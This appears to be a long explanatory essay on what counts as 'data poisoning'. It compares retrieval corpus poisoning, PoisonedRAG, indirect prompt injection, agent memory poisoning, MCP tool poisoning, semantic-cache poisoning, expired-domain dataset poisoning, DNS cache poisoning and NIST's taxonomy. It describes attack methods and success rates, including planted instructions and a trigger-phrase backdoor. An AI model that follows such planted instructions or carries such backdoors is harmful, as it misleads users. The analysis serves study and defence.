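The attack worked best on a retriever called Contriever. A single planted passage in a collection of 2.6 million appeared among the top 20 results for 84.2% of test questions, and at least one of 50 planted passages did so for 99.4%. With another retriever, DPR, the figure for 50 passages was only 18.8%. The attack never worked on BM25, an older method that matches words. These rates measure only whether a passage appeared in the results. Most of the passages were not natural prose, so a reader might have ignored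 them.

Zhong and colleagues write that corpus poisoning "differs from data poisoning" because the attacker changes neither the training data nor the retriever. In the older vocabulary, their attack is closest to evasion, since the attacker designs an input to mislead a trained model. But an ordinary evasion attack disguises an input to change the result for that input, whereas the passage in this attack stays in the collection and spoils other people's search results.

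### False answers to chosen questions

Zou and colleagues attacked both steps. Their attacker picks a question, such as "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?", and a false answer, such as "Tim Cook", and plants a few texts in the database. Each text has to meet two conditions. The retriever must select it for that question, and the language model must give the false answer after reading it. For M questions Qᵢ with false answers Rᵢ, the attacker's problem is

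maximise over Γ: (1/M) · Σ 𝟙[LLM(Qᵢ; E(Qᵢ; D ∪ Γ)) = Rᵢ]

where D is the clean database, Γ is the set of planted texts, E stands for the texts that the retriever selects, and 𝟙 counts 1 for each false answer the attacker gets. This resembles the bilevel problem for data poisoning, except that retrieval takes the place of training. The model's parameters θ do not appear, because they never change.

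In the main experiments, for each question, the attacker planted five texts and the retriever selected five texts. The table gives results for 100 questions and a database of 2,681,468 texts from Wikipedia. The attacker could not see the database or query the retriever or the language model.

| What the attacker planted | Planted share of the texts the model read | Attacker's answer given |
|---|---|---|
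| Text that matches the question but contains no answer | 100% | 3% |
| A false statement, with nothing added to help retrieval | 48% | 69% |
| An instruction to give the false answer | 73% | 62% |
| Text designed to meet both conditions | 96% | 97% |

Both conditions mattered here, but not on every dataset. On HotpotQA, another set of questions, false statements with nothing added to help retrieval succeeded 100% of the time, compared with 99% for the full method.

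The attacker's share of the retrieved texts explains the attack's success better than their share of the database does. Zou and colleagues stress how little poison the attack needs, since five texts are about 0.0002% of the database. But the model receives only the retrieved texts. For the chosen question, the attacker wrote 96% of these, so few contradicted the false answer. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) presents *CorruptRAG*, which limits the attacker to one text per question and reportedly still does better than earlier attacks.

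This attack has no settled name. One version of the *PoisonedRAG* paper has "Knowledge Poisoning Attacks" in its subtitle and another has "Knowledge Corruption Attacks". *PoisonedRAG* says that its method does not poison a training dataset, yet also describes it as a "targeted poisoning attack" on RAG. *RevPRAG* (2024), a study of how to detect such attacks, discusses the "knowledge poisoning attack" under the heading "Retrieval Corruption Attack".

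### Indirect prompt injection

An attacker can also plant instructions. A language model receives its instructions and the documents it reads as one stream of text, so it may follow a command that it finds in a document. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi et al., 2023) introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for such attacks. The attacker leaves instructions in a web page, email or file that an innocent user's assistant later reads, whereas in a direct prompt injection the attacker types them to the model.

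The researchers demonstrated such attacks on several systems, including Bing's chatbot, which could follow instructions in web page text that the user couldn't see. They compared retrieving untrusted text to running untrusted code.

Greshake and colleagues already mention "poisoning the input data" as a way to reach a model that reads a user's files, and they consider the attack conceptually similar to a backdoor. They also note that an injected instruction could persist between sessions if the system copied it into memory.

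### Memory poisoning

Many assistants now keep notes between conversations, such as a user's preferences or the details of a project. So do AI agents, which use a language model to carry out tasks with tools. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on agents, describes memory with two formulas:

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Here Mₜ is the memory after session t, and τₜ is the record of everything that happened in that session. The operation U updates the memory from the record. At the start of a session, the retrieval operation ρ picks out the notes cₜ that seem relevant to the user's request xₜ. If an agent reads a planted web page on Monday, the page becomes part of Monday's record. Some of its text may then enter the memory and influence what the agent does on Friday, even if the page isn't opened again.

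Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) defines memory poisoning as an outsider injecting "unauthorized instructions or 'facts'" into an assistant's memory. "Context poisoning" is a broader term, since the context is everything a model reads before it answers. In MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI, the entry *AI Agent Context Poisoning* covers both stored memories and earlier messages in the same conversation.

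*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes two early attacks that required different levels of access. In AgentPoison (2024), the attacker could write directly to the agent's memory store and succeeded more than 80% of the time by poisoning under 0.1% of the entries. In MINJA (2025), the attacker only sent queries to the agent and got it to save the harmful records itself.

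An attack that starts from an outside document can fail at three points. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) separates writing (the agent saves something derived from the document), retrieval (the agent retrieves the saved note in a later session) and utilisation (the note changes what the agent does). Suppose an agent saves the attacker's information 60% of the time, retrieves the saved note 50% of the time, and acts on a retrieved note 80% of the time. The whole attack succeeds in 24% of attempts. A paper that reported only the last step could give a success rate of 80% for the same attack.

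### Companies that ask to be remembered

In February 2026, Microsoft reported a commercial use of memory poisoning, which it called "AI Recommendation Poisoning". Some websites have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's assistant with a request already filled in. In the cases Microsoft found, the request also included an instruction to remember the company behind the website as a trusted source or to recommend it in future.

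Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 different requests of this kind in links in email traffic, from 31 companies, all of them real businesses. Ready-made software for adding such buttons was available to buy or download free as a marketing aid. The figures count attempts and do not show how many assistants saved the request or later gave biased advice. Microsoft says that the effect varied between assistants and over time.

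The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads* called the same discovery a new "prompt injection method". Both names are correct, because "prompt injection" describes how the text reaches the assistant and "memory poisoning" describes where it stays. Microsoft's report lists the technique under both.

### Tool poisoning

An agent finds out what a tool does by reading its description. Many agents get these descriptions through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to outside services. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) introduced the name "tool poisoning" for an attack in which the supplier of a tool hides instructions in its description. The model reads the full description, but the user usually sees only a shortened version. The attack may work even if the poisoned tool is never used, because its description can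 change how the agent uses a different, trustworthy tool.

Invariant Labs, a security company, called tool poisoning "a specialized form of indirect prompt injections". Later writers have mostly followed this classification. The software developer Simon Willison discusses it as prompt injection, and *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) treats it as a way for an injection to reach the model.

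A tool description can also mislead an agent without containing instructions. *MCP-DPT* (2026), a classification of attacks on MCP, has a separate category for descriptions that call a tool "most accurate" so that the agent prefers it to safer ones. MITRE's similarly named *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning* concerns harmful documents that a legitimate tool fetches, not the tool's description.

### The narrow and the broad position

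On the narrow view, none of this is data poisoning, because no parameters change. The attacker has given a trained model a bad input, and "indirect prompt injection" or simply "corrupted input" is an adequate name for that. Vassilev and colleagues similarly hold that data poisoning requires "training data control", while indirect prompt injection requires "resource control", the ability to change something the model will read while in use. The papers that introduced the terms "corpus poisoning" and "knowledge poisoning" also distinguish their attacks from the poisoning of training data.

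The broad view is based on what these attacks share with data poisoning. The attacker plants data in advance and need not be present when the harm occurs. The effect can last and can reach many users. In both cases, a defender has to start by asking where the data came from and who could have changed them. The 2020 description of the database as a memory also supports this view. If the weights and the database both store the information a system uses, it seems arbitrary to say that only one of them can be poisoned.

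How far the comparison holds depends on where the text is:

| Where the attacker's text is | Whose answers it can affect | How to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| A web page read once | One user, in that conversation | End the conversation |
| One user's saved memory | That user, in later conversations too | Delete the note |
| A shared retrieval database | Anyone whose question retrieves the text | Delete the text |
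| A tool description | Anyone whose agent loads the tool | Remove the tool or correct the description |
| Training data | Anyone who uses the trained model | Retrain the model or train it further |

The argument from lasting effects therefore works for shared databases and tools, but is weaker for personal memory and fails for a page read once. The last column supports the narrow view, because deleting a planted text from a database stops it from influencing new answers, while a model that has already learned from the text does not change when the text is deleted from its training file. Even with a database, deletion cannot undo what an agent has already done.

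*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) offers some evidence for treating stored text as a separate problem. Its attacks on the memories of two agents succeeded 50.46% of the time on average, and it argues that defences against prompt injection fail to address them, though its summary of the results says only that these defences give "incomplete coverage". This evidence is a good reason to have a separate term for memory poisoning, but an agent's memory is still not training data.

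### A document with false facts and no instructions

Suppose someone plants a page in the database stating that the shop opens at midnight. The page contains no instructions, and the assistant is working as designed when it repeats the claim. This is not data poisoning under NIST's short definition, because no model trains on the page.

"Indirect prompt injection" does not fit well either, if an injection has to contain a prompt. Zou and colleagues make this objection themselves, saying that their attack plants knowledge rather than the instructions used in prompt injection. Vassilev and colleagues nevertheless list *PoisonedRAG* under indirect prompt injection, as "knowledge base poisoning". MITRE's *RAG Poisoning* covers both false information and malicious instructions, which avoids the problem.

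A filter that looks for commands in retrieved documents could catch an instruction to say "midnight", but it would miss a false timetable, which contains no commands. Someone would have to check the timetable against another source. "Corpus poisoning" is the better name for this case, provided the writer makes clear that nobody trained a model on the corpus.

The same page can also poison a different system's training data. If one company's assistant retrieves a false Wikipedia edit and another company trains a model on it, the vandal has attacked the assistant through its inputs and the model through its training data.

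### A memory that later becomes training data

Searching a large database for every question is slow and expensive, so some developers want to train on what their systems have retrieved. In *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026), a language model acts as a teacher by making predictions using retrieved evidence. A separate component then learns to adjust the predictions the same model makes without that evidence, so that they match the teacher's. Training changes only this component and leaves the language model's own parameters fixed.

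If the evidence includes the false page about the shop, the teacher may predict "midnight" and the component may learn to do the same. The attacker wrote the evidence but the teacher supplied the label, much as in semi-supervised learning. The component could then keep giving the false answer even after the owner deletes the page.

The planted page was corpus poisoning while the system only retrieved it, and became data poisoning when the component trained on it. The same applies when a developer fine-tunes a model on an agent's saved memories. The narrow view handles this case well, as long as the label applies to each use of the data rather than permanently to the file.

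Intent is less clear, since the attacker may not have known that anyone would train on the page. A spammer who disguises an email only wants that email delivered, even if the filter later trains on it. Someone who poisons a memory or a database wants to change the system's later answers, and training on the planted text is another way to change them. We can therefore reasonably count the second case as data poisoning even if the attacker did not foresee the training.

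### Examples in the prompt

The narrow view is harder to apply to in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt. Suppose a prompt lists the four numbers from the earlier classifier, with 0 and 2 labelled A and 8 and 10 labelled B, and asks for the label of 6. A model that goes by the nearest example answers B. If an attacker has changed the label of the 8 to A, the same model answers A. This looks like label flipping, although the attack has not changed any of the model's parameters.

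Whether an attack changes a model's parameters cannot be the only test for data poisoning. A nearest-neighbour classifier, a much older method than a language model, fits no parameters. It stores labelled examples and gives each new input the label of the closest one. Researchers still call the stored examples training data, and altering them is an ordinary case of data poisoning. A language model that reads the same examples in its prompt may classify new inputs in the same way.

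Vassilev and colleagues count pretraining and fine-tuning as the training stage of a generative model, and place in-context instructions in the deployment stage. If examples in a prompt also belong to the deployment stage, in-context learning is not training, and tampering with those examples is not data poisoning. This keeps the term simple, but it puts tampering with prompt examples and tampering with training examples in different categories, even though a defender might handle both the same way, by checking the labels.

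If a user types four examples into a prompt for a single question, a wrong label affects one answer, and "corrupted input" describes it well enough. But a company might build a spam filter by putting the same 50 labelled emails into every prompt. Those emails serve as a training set, and an attacker who changes their labels affects every message the filter classifies. "Label flipping in the prompt's examples" describes that attack accurately without implying that the model was retrained. The company can reverse the attack by correcting the labels, which would not be enough if it had fine-tuned the model on those emails.

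## DNS cache poisoning and other uses of the word in security

Network engineers use "poisoning" for an older group of attacks, in which an attacker puts a false entry into a store of saved answers. As with a planted text in a database or an agent's memory, deleting the entry stops it from affecting new answers. Atkins and Austein (2004), in *Threat Analysis of the Domain Name System (DNS)*, already used "cache poisoning" for a family of attacks on internet addresses, two years before Newsome, Karp and Song wrote of poisoning a pool of training samples. The dates alone don't show that machine-learning researchers borrowed the word.

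### How a resolver spreads a false address

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates site names, such as shop.example, into the numerical addresses that computers use to reach each other. A user's computer normally sends its query to a resolver, a server that many users share. The resolver gets the answer from an authoritative server, which holds the official records for that name. The resolver then keeps a copy in its cache and reuses it when another user needs the same address.

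Every record has a time to live (TTL), the number of seconds for which a resolver may keep it. *DNS Terminology* (Hoffman and Fujiwara, 2024) explains that this is a maximum, since an operator can shorten it or flush a record early. If a resolver accepts a forged record for shop.example at noon with a TTL of one hour, it will direct users who try to visit the shop to the attacker's server until one o'clock. Then it discards the record and looks up the address again. But the attacker chooses the forged record's TTL, and the DNS standard allows values of up to about 68 years, so how long the effect lasts can depend on whether the operator caps TTLs at a lower value.

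The forgery works because a resolver has few ways to recognise a genuine reply. According to *Measures for Making DNS More Resilient against Forged Answers* (Hubert and van Mook, 2009), it generally accepts the first reply that matches its query in four respects: the question, an identification number, the address the reply comes from, and the address and port (a numbered channel on the resolver) where it arrives. The identification number has 65,536 possible values, so an attacker who knows everything else has a 1 in 65,536 chance with a single guess. If the resolver also picks one of 64,512 ports at random for each query, the chance falls to about 1 in 4.2 billion.

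Many resolvers did not do this in 2008, when the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found that poisoning was much easier than most experts had thought. According to a timeline from DNS-OARC, a research centre for DNS operators, a meeting about the problem took place at Microsoft's offices on 31 March, and almost all vendors released patches on 8 July. The plan was to keep the details secret until 6 August, but someone publicly guessed them on 21 July. The US government's emergency response team, US-CERT, warned that attackers could use tools to reliably poison any domain they chose on most DNS software then in use.

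CERT Coordination Center's *Multiple DNS implementations vulnerable to cache poisoning* (2008) recommended random ports as a practical remedy. *DNS Cache Poisoning Issue ("Kaminsky bug")* (2008), a notice from ISC, which maintains the DNS program BIND, described DNSSEC as the only full solution. DNSSEC adds digital signatures to records so that a resolver can check whether a record came from the authority responsible for the name.

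The CERT Coordination Center mentions "cache pollution" as another name for DNS cache poisoning. Perdisci and colleagues used "pollute" for training samples in 2006, so DNS security and machine learning share both "poisoning" and "pollution".

### ARP, web-cache and SEO poisoning

The Address Resolution Protocol (ARP) does a similar job within a local network, linking a network address to a piece of hardware. Dark Reading's *A Murderers' Row of Poisoning Attacks*, a trade article, explains that a device stores any ARP reply it receives, even one it never requested, and has no way to verify the sender. In ARP poisoning, an attacker sends a false reply so that traffic meant for another machine goes to the attacker's.

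A web cache keeps copies of pages and files so that a site can deliver them quickly. In web-cache poisoning, an attacker sends a request that makes the cache save a harmful response, which it then serves to other visitors.

In SEO poisoning, an attacker uses search engine optimisation (SEO) to make malicious pages rank highly in the results for popular searches, for example by filling the pages with relevant keywords or creating many links to them. The false captions on the oven pictures may have been closer to SEO poisoning than to data poisoning.

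### Looked up or learned

| Attack | What the attacker corrupts | How the system uses it | False entries needed | How long the effect lasts | Does deletion cure it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNS cache poisoning | A saved address for a name | Looks it up | One | Until the record expires or the operator flushes it | Yes, once any other copies have gone |
| ARP poisoning | A saved link between an address and a device | Looks it up | One | Until the entry expires or a correct reply replaces it | Yes, unless the attacker sends another |
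| Web-cache poisoning | A saved page or file | Serves it again | One | Until the copy expires or the owner removes it | Yes, for new visits |
| SEO poisoning | The ranking of search results | Orders pages by it | Varies, often many pages or links | Until the search engine corrects the ranking | Yes, for new searches |
| Data poisoning | Training data | Learns from it | From one example to a large share of the data | As long as the model is in use, unless later training weakens it | Usually not without retraining |

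Data poisoning is better distinguished from the other attacks by how a false entry affects other answers. A forged address for shop.example leaves the address of an unrelated site unchanged, but in the four-example classifier, relabelling the 8 changed the result for 6, which was not in the data. The number of false entries is a less reliable distinction, since Shafahi and colleagues needed only one altered picture to get a fish classified as a dog.

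A false DNS record that redirects queries to another server can divert every lookup under a domain, and Atkins and Austein count records of this type among the most dangerous. But the resolver only follows the record, whereas a trained model applies what it has learned to inputs that were not in its training data.

Deletion is also an imperfect test. Deleting a poisoned example immediately removes its effect on a nearest-neighbour classifier, because the classifier looks up its training examples directly. Dark Reading uses "DNS poisoning" for attacks on authoritative servers as well as caches. If the attacker has changed the official record, flushing a resolver's cache does not help, because the resolver will fetch the same false address again.

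The attacks also differ in how a defender can check an entry. A domain's owner decides its correct address, so a signature from the right authority shows whether a DNS record is genuine. Training data often have no comparable authority to decide which examples are correct. A signature on one of the dictionary emails sent to SpamBayes would have identified the sender, but would not have shown whether the email would mislead the filter.

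In all these uses of the word, an attacker corrupts something a system trusts before the system relies on it. Atkins and Austein write that bad data in a cache can subvert later decisions, and the same could be said of bad training data. This explains why the word suits both, but it is too broad to define data poisoning, since it would also cover a forged timetable on a station wall.

### Caches that reuse a language model's answers

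Running a large language model is slow and expensive, so some services save its answers. A semantic cache stores each question with its answer and reuses the answer when a new question is similar enough, even if a different user asks it. In *When Cache Poisoning Meets LLM Systems*, a paper for a 2026 security conference, Wu, Wang and colleagues show that attackers can poison such caches.

The cache compares questions as lists of numbers, as a retriever does. One measure it can use for two lists a and b is cosine similarity:

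cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

In a simplified example, each question is represented by a list of two numbers, and a stored question has the list (0.6, 0.8). The similarity threshold is 0.8, the default in GPTCache, an open-source semantic cache. A new question with the list (0.8, 0.6) has a similarity of 0.96, so the cache returns the stored answer. A question with the list (1, 0) has a similarity of 0.6, so it goes to the language model, and the cache saves the new answer. Real lists are far longer, and GPTCache uses a second model for the final comparison.

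The attacker, an ordinary user, asks a question that the cache will treat as similar to a target question but that leads the model to give an answer the attacker chose. The cache saves that answer and returns it to people who later ask the target question. In one of the paper's examples, a parent who asks whether a child can take aspirin gets the answer that a low dose is safe.

The attack succeeded 88% of the time on GPTCache with text answers and 81% with generated images. It succeeded 82% of the time on AWS's semantic cache, 89% on Azure's and 87% on Alibaba's, although the attackers did not know which model these cloud providers used to compare questions.

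A poisoned entry can disappear quickly. GPTCache holds 1,000 entries by default and removes old ones to make room, while Alibaba's default setting deletes an entry after 10 seconds. An attacker can plant the false answer again, however. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the effect may not persist on a busy service, but argue that even occasional false answers could mislead many people over time.

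They present the attack as a return of DNS and web-cache poisoning, and it does have the same structure, with one user's false entry reaching others. But unlike a DNS resolver, which matches names exactly, a semantic cache matches questions by resemblance, so one false entry can answer many differently worded questions. Signatures would not help much, because the service's own model wrote the false answer and the attacker did not forge it.

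This is cache poisoning rather than data poisoning, because the language model does not change. The model doesn't read the stored answer before the user receives it, whereas it does read a text planted in a retrieval database. If a developer trained a model on the saved answers, this would become data poisoning, as it would with an agent's memory.

### Buying expired domains

Another attack depends on the DNS without corrupting it. Publishers of large image datasets often release only a list of web addresses with captions, because storing and sharing the images would cost too much or raise copyright and privacy problems. Anyone training on the dataset has to download the images, perhaps years after the publisher made the list. By then, some of the domain names have expired, and anyone can buy them.

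Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues pointed out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) that the new owner of a domain can serve different pictures at the addresses a dataset lists. They called this "split-view poisoning" because the dataset's publisher and its later user see different data. They calculated that for at most $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of each of the ten datasets they studied. In LAION-400M, 0.01% is about 41,000 of the 408 million listed pictures.

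They also estimated how much of each dataset an attacker could control for $1,000. Their text gives a range of at least 0.02% to 0.79%, but their list of individual datasets gives lower bounds from 0.01% to 0.61%. For LAION-400M, they estimated at least 0.05%, or about 204,000 pictures.

An attack can work with far fewer pictures. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the total, and trained a model similar to CLIP on it. They chose pictures whose captions suited the attack and whose domains would have cost $1,000 altogether. The model put a target picture in the attacker's chosen class 60% of the time. A second attack, meant to make a safety filter flag a target picture as unsuitable, succeeded more than 90% of the time.

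Carlini and Terzis assumed in 2021 that the attacker also writes the captions, but here the captions were fixed in the published list. This complicates the term "clean-label", which usually requires that the attacker not control the labels. The attacker here meets that condition but can still make a caption wrong by swapping the picture it describes. Defining clean-label poisoning by who controls the labels works only if whoever assigns a label sees the final version of the example.

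To find out how many people were at risk, the researchers bought six expired domains for each dataset and logged requests for the missing pictures. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, though they served no pictures. They also looked for signs that someone had already carried out the attack. In the CC3M dataset, one domain now returned different pictures because its new owner, a speculator, answered every request with an advertisement. This altered the training data, but it was not data poisoning, because nothing suggests that the speculator wanted to influence a model.

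Non-malicious changes are also common. When Carlini and colleagues downloaded LAION-400M again in 2022, about 175 million of its pictures, more than 40%, no longer closely matched the originals. They examined a few thousand of the affected domains and found none that seemed malicious.

They recommend publishing a cryptographic hash of each picture, a short code that changes if the file does, so that users can reject any picture that has changed since the publisher saw it. This check also rejects pictures with harmless changes, such as resizing, and it would not catch a picture that was already poisoned when the publisher made the list.

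This attack does not involve DNS poisoning. The attacker owns the domain, so the resolver gives the correct address and a DNSSEC signature would confirm it. The attack relies on the false assumption that the address still leads to the same picture.

The paper's second attack is the false Wikipedia edit described earlier, timed to come just before a periodic copy of the site. The copy resembles a cache that never expires, so reverting the edit on the live page does not remove it from the copy.

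### A forged address and a dataset download

Suppose the shop still owns shop.example, which hosts 500 of the 100,000 pictures in a dataset. An attacker who wants to corrupt models gets a false address for the domain into a university's resolver. While that address is cached, a researcher at the university downloads the dataset. The download program fetches 500 pictures from the attacker's server, and the researcher trains a model on the full set.

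This attack is both DNS cache poisoning and data poisoning. It is DNS cache poisoning because the resolver stored a forged record and returned it when queried, and data poisoning because an adversary controlled part of the data on which a model trained. NIST leaves conventional cyberattacks out of its taxonomy, but its definition of data poisoning does not depend on how the adversary gained control of the data. The two terms describe different stages of the attack, which involved one false DNS record and 500 poisoned examples.

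Each stage also needs its own remedy. Flushing the resolver's cache protects later downloads, but the 500 pictures remain on the researcher's disk. Deleting them keeps them out of the next model's training data, though the model already trained on them still needs to be repaired.

Suppose instead that the attacker only wanted to steal the passwords of the shop's customers, and the researcher's program happened to download whatever the false site returned. That would be DNS cache poisoning with accidental damage to a dataset, but not data poisoning, for the same reason that the speculator's advertisements were not.

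Carlini and colleagues exclude interference with network traffic from their study, noting that it could only make their attacks more successful. Cache poisoning would reach fewer people than buying a domain, because a poisoned resolver misdirects only its own users, and only until the record expires. Encrypted connections are another obstacle, since the attacker's server would normally lack a valid certificate for the shop's name. Hubert and van Mook warned in 2009 that someone who temporarily controlled the DNS could also obtain a certificate, because some issuers checked only that the applicant could answer an email. Poisoning one university's resolver would not be enough to get that certificate, because the issuer would also have to receive a false address.

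### Evidence that the word misleads people

The shared vocabulary could confuse readers. A Dark Reading article defines poisoning as intentionally giving bad information to the components of a system, a definition that would include evasion. It uses "poisoning data" for a campaign that redirected the internet traffic of more than 40 organisations, although no machine learning was involved. It also calls tampering with training data "model poisoning", a term that federated learning researchers use for false updates. The article does explain the attacks separately, so a careful reader would not mistake one for another.

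The word "poisoning" is also likely to cause confusion in literature searches. *Generating Comprehensive Data with Protocol Fuzzing* (Zou and Sun, 2020) describes how to produce training data for neural networks that detect network attacks, including ARP and DNS cache poisoning. Zou and Sun carried out each attack thousands of times, varied the contents of the network messages and labelled the recorded traffic automatically. A search for "poisoning" and "training data" would find this paper, although its data are correctly labelled examples of poisoning attacks and have not themselves been poisoned. They would be poisoned if someone secretly relabelled the DNS attacks as harmless so that the detector learned to ignore them.

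These cases show how a misunderstanding could arise, but they don't show that anyone has misread a glossary or misclassified an incident because of it, and there is little evidence of harm.

More specific search terms help only partly. Fendley and colleagues also required the name of a language model and a word for training. A search like theirs would exclude most work on DNS attacks, but it could still return Wu and colleagues' study of semantic caches. Excluding every paper that mentions the DNS would remove Zou and Sun's paper, but also Carlini and colleagues' paper, which is about data poisoning.

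## What NIST and other official definitions include and leave out

Vassilev and colleagues note that different communities use different terms for attacks on machine learning, and they wrote NIST's 2025 report partly to give those communities a common vocabulary. It is the fourth NIST document on the subject since 2019. In all four, an attacker's false label counts as poisoning. But NIST's definition has changed, and the 2025 report still uses "data poisoning" in both a wide and a narrow sense.

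### The 2019 draft

NIST published the first version of its taxonomy for comment in October 2019. Tabassi, Burns and colleagues (2019) compiled *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* from more than a dozen surveys of the field. Where those surveys defined a term differently, Tabassi and colleagues preferred the most recent, general and common definition.

NIST's 2019 draft "A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning" uses "poisoning" as another name for "causative attack", a term from 2006, but gives it a wider meaning that includes "logic corruption", in which an attacker tampers with the learning algorithm, as well as changes to the training data. Changes to the data are either injection, which adds new examples, or manipulation, which alters the labels or features of existing ones. Poisoning is "indirect" if the attacker can reach the data only before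 the system processes it for training. The 2008 dictionary attack on SpamBayes was indirect in this sense, since the attacker wrote emails and SpamBayes turned them into word counts.

The glossary has 104 entries, but none for "data poisoning" or "backdoor". Its entry for "poisoning attack" describes an attacker who wants to increase the number of misclassified samples by injecting a small fraction of carefully designed samples. That definition fits the 2012 attack on support vector machines well, but not the restaurant's false delivery times, which have no classes to misclassify. It doesn't clearly fit a bridge point either, since a bridge point merges clusters without mislabeling anything.

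The rest of the draft covers more than this glossary entry. Tabassi and colleagues name unsupervised learning as a possible target and mention injected samples that shift the boundary of a centroid model. Someone who read only the glossary could therefore conclude that attacks on unlabelled data are not poisoning, although the main text implies that they are.

The draft also separates the consequences of an attack from the attack itself, because the result may differ from what the attacker wanted. For example, an attacker who relabels training data to ruin a classifier may harm only one clinic's patients. The later editions classify attacks by the attacker's objective instead.

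### From misclassification to control

On 8 March 2023, NIST withdrew the 2019 draft and published a new one. The new draft, by Alina Oprea and Apostol Vassilev, divided attacks into evasion, "data and model poisoning", and attacks on privacy. Commenters included the FBI, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, and Google. The final version appeared in January 2024, although NIST calls it the 2023 edition.

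In that edition, Vassilev and colleagues define data poisoning as an attack in which the adversary controls a subset of the training data "by either inserting or modifying training samples". The definition no longer mentions misclassification, a small fraction or careful design, so it covers bridge points, false delivery times and labels that an attacker flips at random. They define model poisoning separately, as an attack in which the adversary controls the model and its parameters.

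The 2025 edition repeats this wording in its main text. Neither version mentions deletion, so it is still unclear whether only removing examples counts as poisoning. The 2019 draft may have covered deletion, since its glossary defines "dataset modification" simply as altering the training data directly.

The definition of the wider term, "poisoning attack", has also changed. The 2023 glossary defines it as any adversarial attack on machine learning at training time. Taken literally, this includes stealing a copy of the training data while a model is learning from it. The 2019 draft avoided this by listing "data access" as a separate kind of attack on training. The 2025 glossary avoids it by requiring that the adversary "interferes with a model", which copying data does not do. But the main text of the 2025 edition still describes poisoning as adversarial attacks during the training stage.

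The 2019 draft refers to adversaries with "malevolent intentions". This would make it hard to classify artists who alter their pictures with Nightshade, since they want to protect their work. The 2025 edition's phrase "deliberate interference" fits them better, because they interfere deliberately whether or not they are malevolent.

### What each attack requires

The 2025 edition classifies attacks on predictive AI, such as a spam filter, separately from attacks on generative AI, such as a chatbot. For predictive AI, Vassilev and colleagues list six attacker capabilities. Four involve control over the training data, the model's parameters, the inputs at deployment ("testing data"), or the source code of the learning algorithm. The fifth is the ability to query the model. The sixth, "label limit", is really a restriction, because it means the attacker does not control the labels.

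Each type of attack also has an identifier that begins with "NISTAML". The table shows the poisoning attacks on predictive AI.

| Attack | Identifier | Listed under | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | .013 | Availability | Control of training data |
| Clean-label poisoning | .012 | Availability and integrity | Control of training data, but not labels |
| Targeted poisoning | .024 | Integrity | Control of training data |
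| Backdoor poisoning | .023 | Integrity | Control of training data and deployment inputs, or of source code |
| Clean-label backdoor | .021 | Integrity | Control of training data and deployment inputs, but not labels |
| Model poisoning | .011, .026 and .051 | Availability, integrity and supply chain | Control of the model |

The edition is inconsistent about how much of the training data the attacker may control. Its glossary says "part" under "data poisoning" but "some or all" under "training data control", the capability that data poisoning uses. In the 2023 edition, the entry for "training data control" said "a part". The newer wording is better, since a company that publishes a poisoned dataset controls all of it, but changing both entries would have been clearer.

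An attack isn't always data poisoning, even when the attacker controls all the training data. Suppose someone downloads a language model and fine-tunes it on examples of harmful requests with helpful answers, so that it stops refusing them. This person controls all of the fine-tuning data and acts against the developer's wishes. Vassilev and colleagues call this "fine-tuning circumvention" and base it on control of the model. They don't explain why it isn't also data poisoning. One possible reason is that the person knowingly changes their own copy, so nobody trains on the bad data unknowingly.

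Label flipping also has two descriptions. In the glossary, the adversary can only change training labels. In the main text, the adversary generates examples with incorrect or altered labels, which could include new examples. With the four-example classifier, relabelling the 8 as A fits both descriptions, but adding a 20 labelled A fits only the second.

### Two meanings of "data poisoning"

The glossary's definition of data poisoning includes clean-label attacks, targeted attacks, and backdoors planted through the data. But the identifier called "Data Poisoning" (NISTAML.013) is narrower for predictive AI. It appears only under availability, and in the main text it is next to the heading "Availability Poisoning".

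This could matter to a security team that labels its incidents with NIST's identifiers. If the team counted data poisoning incidents by searching for .013, it would find the dictionary emails sent to SpamBayes but miss the altered dog pictures that got a fish misclassified, because a targeted attack has the identifier .024. The count would be too low, since both attacks are data poisoning by the glossary's definition.

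In the list for generative AI, the identifier .013 appears under both availability and integrity, so it has a wider meaning for a chatbot than for a spam filter.

The numbering is inconsistent in other ways. Numbers beginning .01 belong to availability and those beginning .02 to integrity, so model poisoning has a different number under each heading. But clean-label poisoning has the same number, .012, under both, even though that is an availability number. The identifier .037, which comes under privacy, appears in the index as "Training Data Attacks", but in the main text it is beside a paragraph about data poisoning and model poisoning, neither of which has to involve private information.

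NIST has acknowledged at least one mistake in the index. Its web page for the 2025 edition by Vassilev and colleagues has a notice, dated 3 June 2025, of an error on page x, which contains the list for predictive AI and the start of the one for generative AI. NIST does not describe the error in the notice, so it may have nothing to do with data poisoning. NIST had already uploaded a corrected file on 1 April 2025, with new author affiliations and better descriptions of the figures for readers who can't see them. The web page does not list a later edition.

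Classifying attacks by objective also causes trouble when one attack can serve several objectives. Vassilev and colleagues write that poisoning can violate availability or integrity, but in their section on privacy they describe research in which poisoning helps with property inference, or learning a fact about a training set as a whole. For example, an attacker might want to know what fraction of a hospital's records concern patients with a certain condition. Adding suitable records before training can make it easier to tell from the model's answers whether that fraction is high or low. This is data poisoning by the glossary's definition, but the list for predictive AI doesn't include any kind of poisoning under privacy.

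The attack that used 250 documents to train language models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase is similarly hard to classify. The trigger makes it a backdoor, which the generative list puts under integrity and privacy. But gibberish is useless to the person who asked, so the attack seems more like a loss of availability.

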